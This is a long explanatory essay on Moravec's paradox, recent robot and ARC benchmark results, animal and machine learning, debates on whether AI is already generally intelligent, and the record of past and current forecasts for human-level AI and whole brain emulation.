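In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts or do an intelligence test as well as an adult, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He thought this was because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. We find algebra harder than walking across a cluttered room because the parts of the brain that manage walking work so well that we don't notice them, and we have nothing similar for algebra.

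A second, more recent explanation is that the internet is full of written reasoning that models can learn from, but has almost no record of the forces in someone's fingers as they pick up a sock.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, reports a similar finding that even in puzzles on a screen, how hard a task is for people doesn't correlate with how hard it is for AI systems.

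A robot test from November 2026 illustrates the paradox. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the company Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to move it, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and was then tested in scenes with a different layout and lighting.

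All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, also got full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got five dishes into the rack between them. The main difficulty was grasping. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

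These models weren't designed to control hands, so their failures may be due as much to the link to the robot as to limits in their intelligence. Laurente-Ticong gives an example from another group, Robocurve, in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the same model but modified control software, it succeeded in ten out of ten attempts, up from five, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. That is a big improvement for such an easy change, but a child can stand the bottles up in a few seconds.

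Systems built for robots do better in places that engineers have arranged for them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. On a production line, the same parts keep arriving in the same place. Clearing up a kitchen might take 20 actions with unfamiliar objects. Even if a robot kept its 96 per cent success rate there, it would complete all 20 without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time, assuming each failure is independent (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

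None of these tests compares a robot with an animal, and some of the tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, are beyond a mouse too. The embodied Turing test proposed by Zador and colleagues would compare them directly, for example by checking whether an artificial beaver can build a dam. Researchers could begin with simple animals and work up to mammals.

A reasonable version of the test for a mouse would be to release the robot in an overgrown garden it had never seen and leave it there for a month. It would have to find its own energy, stay out of the rain and avoid the cat. Robots that depend on engineers to recharge and repair them would fail within a day or so, however good they were at mathematics. This is the sceptics' strongest argument. Their complaint was always about ants and bees, and they can fairly say that 2026's results in language and mathematics do little to address it.

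### Learning as animals do

Animals can learn some things from very little experience. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off lights and clicks when they drank. Some of the rats then became ill, and in later tests they avoided the sweet taste but not the lights and clicks. Other rats got electric shocks while drinking, and they avoided the lights and clicks instead. In later experiments, a single illness could be enough to make an animal avoid a taste, even if the illness began hours after the meal.

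The rats were born ready to connect illness with food and pain with sights and sounds, as Zador's argument about inborn wiring would predict. Similarly, Astra draws on its training when it works out a new game in fewer moves than most people. Machines can now learn something new without thousands of examples, at least when it is a small abstract game.

A language model's connection strengths are normally fixed once training ends, so it retains what it learns during a game only while the record of the game stays in its context, the text it can work with at one time. Engineers can train the model further, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem they call catastrophic forgetting.

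Developers have found partial substitutes. According to Vellum, Astra in OpenAI's programming tool keeps notes when its context fills up and can search earlier parts of the work. Notes work well for facts, such as why the first attempt to fix a bug failed, but they are much less useful for skills, just as a book is little help in learning to ride a bicycle.

Children also learn from far fewer words than a large model does, but Yann LeCun, one of Zador's co-authors, thinks that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte per second:

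16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

At three bytes per token, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has processed about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. By this count, the child has taken in slightly more data through sight. LeCun concludes that no machine will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

The calculation is a useful corrective, but it can't be the whole explanation. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still grow up to think and talk as well as anyone else. The calculation also treats all bytes as equal, although one second of looking at a wall is almost identical to the next. Either children learn mostly from a small part of what they take in, or they are born with much of what they need.

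### Has human-level AI already arrived?

In February 2026 Nature published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that AI has achieved general intelligence. They understand general intelligence as competence across many areas, with enough depth in each. They don't think a machine has to be good at everything, since no human is, or that it has to think as we do or avoid all mistakes. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want to judge AI the same way. They cite a 2025 experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a language model at the same time and had to say which was which. The judges picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

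On that definition their conclusion is reasonable, and the mathematics and ARC results from later in the year strengthened it. The weak point is the inference from tests to general ability. We can learn a lot about people from tests because human abilities are correlated. If someone can do research mathematics, you can safely assume they can also count the chairs in a room and remember tomorrow what you told them today. AI systems' abilities are uneven in ways that no person's are, so a high score on one task is much weaker evidence about their other abilities. How hard a task is for people also doesn't track how hard it is for machines, which is a reason against judging both by the same sample of tasks.

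The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do badly when a situation differs too much from their training examples. He thinks intelligence requires dealing reliably with unfamiliar situations, so a system that fails unpredictably isn't intelligent, however impressive its successes are. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against his claim about neural networks, because those games were new to it, but the low success rates on real work support his claim.

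LeCun sets a different standard. He thinks an intelligent system must understand the physical world, have a lasting memory, reason, and plan, and he has said that today's AI is less intelligent than a house cat. He is plainly right that machines don't yet meet this standard if it includes physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Those tasks are irrelevant to whether AI can do the work that people do at a computer, and evidence from offices and research labs matters more for that question.

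ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did this for the skills in one set of games. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra has artificial general intelligence, because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire and no single test could show that.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of colleagues proposed a way to score AI systems against a well-educated adult. The score gives equal weight to ten broad areas, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, drawn from a widely used theory of human mental abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. The score doesn't cover physical skills.

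GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Since the areas have equal weight, a system that was perfect at everything else but formed no lasting memories would score 90 per cent. Most people would hesitate to say that a colleague who forgot each day's work overnight was 90 per cent as capable as one who remembered it.

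## How have predictions fared, and what is forecast now?

We can't tell from GPT-5's score of 57 per cent how long the remaining 43 percentage points will take. AI researchers have been estimating how long their goals will take since the 1950s, and brain modellers since the 2000s. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so we can check those predictions, along with some of their critics' claims about what would never happen.

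### "Any work a man can do"

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do".

The prediction that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years took forty to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem took about as long, if one counts the program that settled the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996. By 1985, when machines were supposed to be able to do "any work" a person can, they could do very little of it.

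In November 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. He later said the magazine had misquoted him. But he had written in a 1967 book that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that prediction was also wrong.

In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that no chess program could play even amateur chess, with two years left before Simon's deadline. He was right about the deadline, but a program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. People have retold the story ever since as if he had said that no computer would ever play well. That is the best-known denial from those years, but Dreyfus probably never made it, as he was describing the programs of 1965.

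Dreyfus did make a subtler mistake about chess. He thought that masters see promising moves without working through the alternatives, and that a program that could only work through them would run into trouble. His description of human players may well be correct, but a machine didn't have to play like them to win. Deep Blue won by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

### The cat-brain dispute

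On 18 November 2009, IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha announced that they had simulated a brain similar to a cat's, as eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports. Their network had about 1.6 billion simple neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Modha kept correcting journalists who called it a cat brain, and told them it was a "cat-scale" simulation.

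Henry Markram, who had started Blue Brain with IBM in 2005 and was now competing with Modha's group, was furious. He wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to many reporters, that the work was a scam and "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his argument that point neurons without branches or detailed ion channels leave out 99.999 per cent of the brain. Tennenbaum later made almost the same complaint about all digital simulations, including Markram's.

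Markram was right that IBM hadn't built anything like a cat brain, but the same criticism applied to his own model, Blue Brain. In a book excerpt published in Scientific American as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung says that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. He thought Blue Brain's most serious flaw was that it had no clear criterion for success. Terry Sejnowski made a similar point in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. Neither model had senses or muscles, and the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than the brain activity of a waking cat.

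Sejnowski also noted that the two rivals agreed about the date. Modha expected the largest supercomputer to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019, and Markram had promised a human brain for the same year. Both predictions were wrong, and even the Fudan team's 2024 network ran far slower than real time.

In 2009, IEEE Spectrum illustrated how far the field still had to go by noting that nobody could simulate a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Fifteen years later, Shiu and colleagues came close. Their model had fewer than a ten-thousandth as many neurons as IBM's network, and its neurons were about as crude as the ones Markram had dismissed. The important difference was that Shiu and colleagues had a real wiring diagram, which neither IBM nor Blue Brain had.

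### A human brain in ten years

Markram made his promise at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford on 22 July 2009. In his recorded talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, he says his mission is to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, according to The Atlantic's article *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). He added that if it worked, he would send a hologram to speak at the conference.

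A filmmaker who followed Blue Brain for a decade says in Scientific American that about three years in, he noticed "a definite lack of progress along the road map towards a human brain", although visitors could watch beautiful animations of simulated rat cortex set to *The Blue Danube*. People at the project soon began to say they needed a larger one.

In January 2013, the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project for funding of about a billion euros over ten years. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* noted at the time that Markram had been saying "within a decade" for years. With the new project, the predicted date moved from 2019 to 2023.

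Many neuroscientists objected. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the Human Brain Project's executive committee cut most of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July, 154 European neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reports that more than 500 had signed three days later.

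The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) warned that the project's approach was so narrow that it might well fail to meet its goals, though it didn't argue that simulating a brain is impossible. It also criticised the project's management, asked for an independent review, and said the signatories would boycott part of the project's funding if the Commission ignored them. This forecast did much better than Markram's. A committee of outside specialists largely agreed with the signatories, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to dissolve the executive committee.

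The project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts the final cost at €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. About 500 scientists produced a detailed atlas of some 200 brain structures and a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons. They also began a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. The project's tools and data remain available on the EBRAINS platform.

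Opinions of the project depend on what it is compared with. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes the Commission's own ten-year assessment as strongly positive and quotes it on the project's "transformative impact" on several fields. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who belonged to the project, was less impressed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he told Scientific American. The assessors credited the project with useful tools and discoveries, which it did produce, but Markram had raised the money by promising something else.

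### What neuroscientists expected in 2014

While the letter was circulating, Gary Marcus and the neuroscientist Jeremy Freeman were about to publish *The Future of the Brain*, a collection of essays by leading researchers. According to Live Science's *'The Future of the Brain'*, the editors saw the book more as a time capsule than a prediction, one that would let later readers compare its expectations with what had happened.

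Several of the essays were about measurement, where progress has been uneven. Misha Ahrens wrote about recording the whole brain of a zebrafish larva. He and a colleague had already reported in 2013 recording more than 80 per cent of its neurons about once a second, and the highest share reached by 2025 was still about 80 per cent. Anthony Zador proposed mapping connections by giving each neuron a genetic barcode and reading the barcodes by DNA sequencing. The method now shows which regions a neuron's axon reaches, but the complete wiring diagrams of flies were made with electron microscopes.

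Seung made one of the better predictions from this period in his excerpt, where he explained why the worm might be a misleading test. Its 300 neurons belong to about 100 types, so nearly every neuron, together with its counterpart on the other side of the body, may need its own model. A large brain has far fewer types than neurons, so the wiring should matter more. Modellers found roughly this when a simulated fly brain with identical neurons worked better than any simulation of the worm.

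### Will we still be wondering in 2100?

The most careful sceptical forecast about AI came from Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT's Technology Review. The article was a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and to transform human life beyond recognition in 2045, in what he called the "singularity".

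Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers wouldn't be enough, because someone would also have to write software as clever as a person. They thought this would require a deep scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought. They argued that progress slows down because the brain turns out to be more complicated as scientists learn more about it, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They wrote that at the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near".

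Kurzweil replied a week later that the brain can't be that complicated, because the genome that specifies it fits into about 50 million bytes once its repetition is removed. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. Zador later used the same limit on what the genome can hold to explain inborn skills. But short rules can produce something very hard to understand, and an adult's brain also holds a lifetime of learning that isn't in the genome.

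So far, Kurzweil has been closer on how capable machines would become, and Allen and Greaves on how slowly neuroscience would advance. Both sides expected much of the progress in AI to depend on understanding the brain, but engineers made most of it without that understanding. If the complexity brake exists, it has slowed neuroscience but has done little to slow language models. Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2100, but it would have to be for a reason other than slow progress in neuroscience.

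Miguel Nicolelis made a prediction with no date when he told Technology Review in February 2013 that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it". Nobody has reproduced a human brain, so he hasn't been proved wrong. But he could have said this just as safely in any year so far, whether or not it's true, so we can learn very little from his record.

### How forecasters misjudge AI

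Experts who made measurable forecasts about AI in the 2020s mostly underestimated its progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7 per cent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 per cent.

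In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that asked how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. AI experts gave an average chance of 8.6 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores.

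People have often expected too much of AI when forecasting how well it would do a job rather than a test. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But in 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, over 50% more than in 2016, because radiologists also do a lot of other work.

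Simon made the same kind of error with chess, and the journalists who wrote about IBM's cat-scale brain simulation made it with the number of neurons. Both took the part they could measure and assumed the rest would follow. Sceptics tend to make the opposite error. They correctly see that today's method won't succeed, and conclude that no method will, or not for a very long time.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to be exciting but late enough that the forecaster rarely has to answer for it. Ambitious promises can also attract funding. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary told Scientific American that it isn't clear the Human Brain Project would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

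### Current forecasts for brain emulation

Maximilian Schons gives the most detailed current forecast in an essay for Asimov Press. Early in 2026, he estimated that someone could build an accurate emulation of a fruit fly's or young fish's brain in three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and of a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions.

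Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse brain could easily take ten years longer and the human brain 20 to 50. His range for a human brain therefore runs from the late 2040s to about the end of the century. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so none would have a particular person's memories.

Neuroscientists in general expect it to take longer. The table compares Schons's dates with the even-odds dates from Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey.

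| | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | fly or fish, about 2029 to 2034 | 2030s, perhaps 2040s | late 2040s to about 2100 |
| Survey of neuroscientists | worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |

The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and the fish, but this isn't independent support, because its scientist Anton Arkhipov worked on the same review. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* is also an appeal for funding, and ends with a list of projects for donors, costing from $100,000 to $10 billion. Markram wanted funding too. But Schons gives error bars, starts with an animal whose behaviour he can check, and makes each step depend on the one before. If nobody has a good emulation of the fly brain by 2034, the later dates will be wrong as well.

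Schons's date for the mouse looks the most doubtful. He writes in his guide that recording a mouse's whole brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would therefore need software that can infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, an approach he calls speculative.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to treat this sort of uncertainty more formally. He assigned random values to the unknowns, such as the level of detail required, the funding and the speed of progress in scanning, then calculated an arrival date. He repeated this many times to get a distribution of dates. Sandberg found a significant chance of human brain emulation before 2064, if it's feasible at all. In the runs where it arrived early, a fairly crude model of the brain was usually enough.

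### Current forecasts for human-level AI

Forecasts for human-level AI differ even more, largely because forecasters aren't all predicting the same thing. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the views of a panel of experts and superforecasters. Under its strict definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

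AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, and asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions with specific tests. The easier one requires a single system to do well on a school mathematics exam and a set of language puzzles, learn an old video game, and pass as human in a fairly undemanding text conversation. The harder one requires it to pass as human for two hours under expert questioning, do well on a wide range of exam questions, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car.

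| Forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question (July 2026) | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question (July 2026) | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 |

The condition on the last two dates is easy to overlook. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Someone who accepted both this and the experts' median date would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

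0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. The date at which they thought AGI more likely than not would be later than 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects it much sooner. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far exceed human intelligence by the end of that year. The group presented this as a plausible course of events rather than a firm date, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo said his own estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In April 2026 the group estimated that AI systems' time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

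### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked the similar question of when machines could do the same for every occupation, they gave a median of 2116. Given that 69-year gap, the researchers probably had no precise date in mind, and it would be a mistake to treat either figure as a measurement. The median date for every task had also moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey.

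The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether current trends will continue. Suppose an AI system counts as human-level once it can finish tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. On METR's kind of test, GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a horizon of about 40 hours. That horizon would have to grow 50-fold, or double 5.6 times. A pessimist could start instead from the 16 minutes that Naam found for 80 per cent success on real work at OpenAI, in which case the horizon would have to double 12.9 times.

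| Starting point, late 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 16 minutes | late 2030 | mid-2034 |

Even the slowest of these reaches that point by 2034. A forecaster who says 2050 must therefore expect the trend to slow down a lot, or think that long tasks with checkable answers leave out much of what people do at work.

Both are reasonable. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computers indefinitely, and the 80 per cent horizon in OpenAI's own figures hardly moved between March and October 2026. Forecasters with the earliest dates expect the opposite because they think AI systems will increasingly do AI research themselves, which would make the doublings come faster.

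In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. Given the record on MATH and the olympiad, that seems a good reason to move the panel's date earlier. It's harder to say how much earlier, because experts have underestimated test scores far more consistently than they have underestimated AI's effect on real work.

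### Which is likely to come first?

Most people who have forecast both expect human-level AI well before a human brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, puts emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, assuming AGI hasn't arrived by then, and finds essentially no overlap between the two sets of dates. That finding is a little too strong, because Schons's forecast of the late 2040s for emulation is very close to the expert panel's 2050 for AI. However, Schons's date is optimistic, and the panel's may well be pessimistic.

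AI researchers can try an idea on a computer and often see within days whether it works. Brain modellers depend on animal experiments and may wait months for the images. Money makes a big difference too. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the world has spent about half a billion dollars a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades, which is tiny compared with spending on AI. Unfinished AI is also useful enough to sell, which pays for the next version, while a partial simulation of a mouse brain probably wouldn't sell for much.

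Human-level AI might then bring emulation forward, though perhaps by less than one might expect. Schons expects AI to help enormously with some steps, such as tracing neurons. But the full process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemical processes. The essay on the AI transition estimates that emulation could arrive several years after AGI, but probably not within several months, because preparing and scanning a human brain would take months, as would testing the methods on mice. Running the emulation in real time would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so there would be little reason to use an emulated person for work that a cheaper AI could do.

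Brain emulation could still arrive before human-level AI. Governments might stop the development of more capable AI for decades while leaving neuroscience alone. AI might stall because it lacks something that brains have, which would give companies a strong reason to spend money finding out what it is. Emulation could also turn out to be easy, as in the runs of Sandberg's model where crude models of neurons were enough.

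In one sense, though, emulation can't come before human-level AI, because a fast enough emulation of a human brain that could also learn would itself be human-level AI. Many forecasts of emulation are about something less. The essay on the AI transition points out that they generally mean simulating a brain for a few seconds, which might be possible decades before an emulation could hold down a job.
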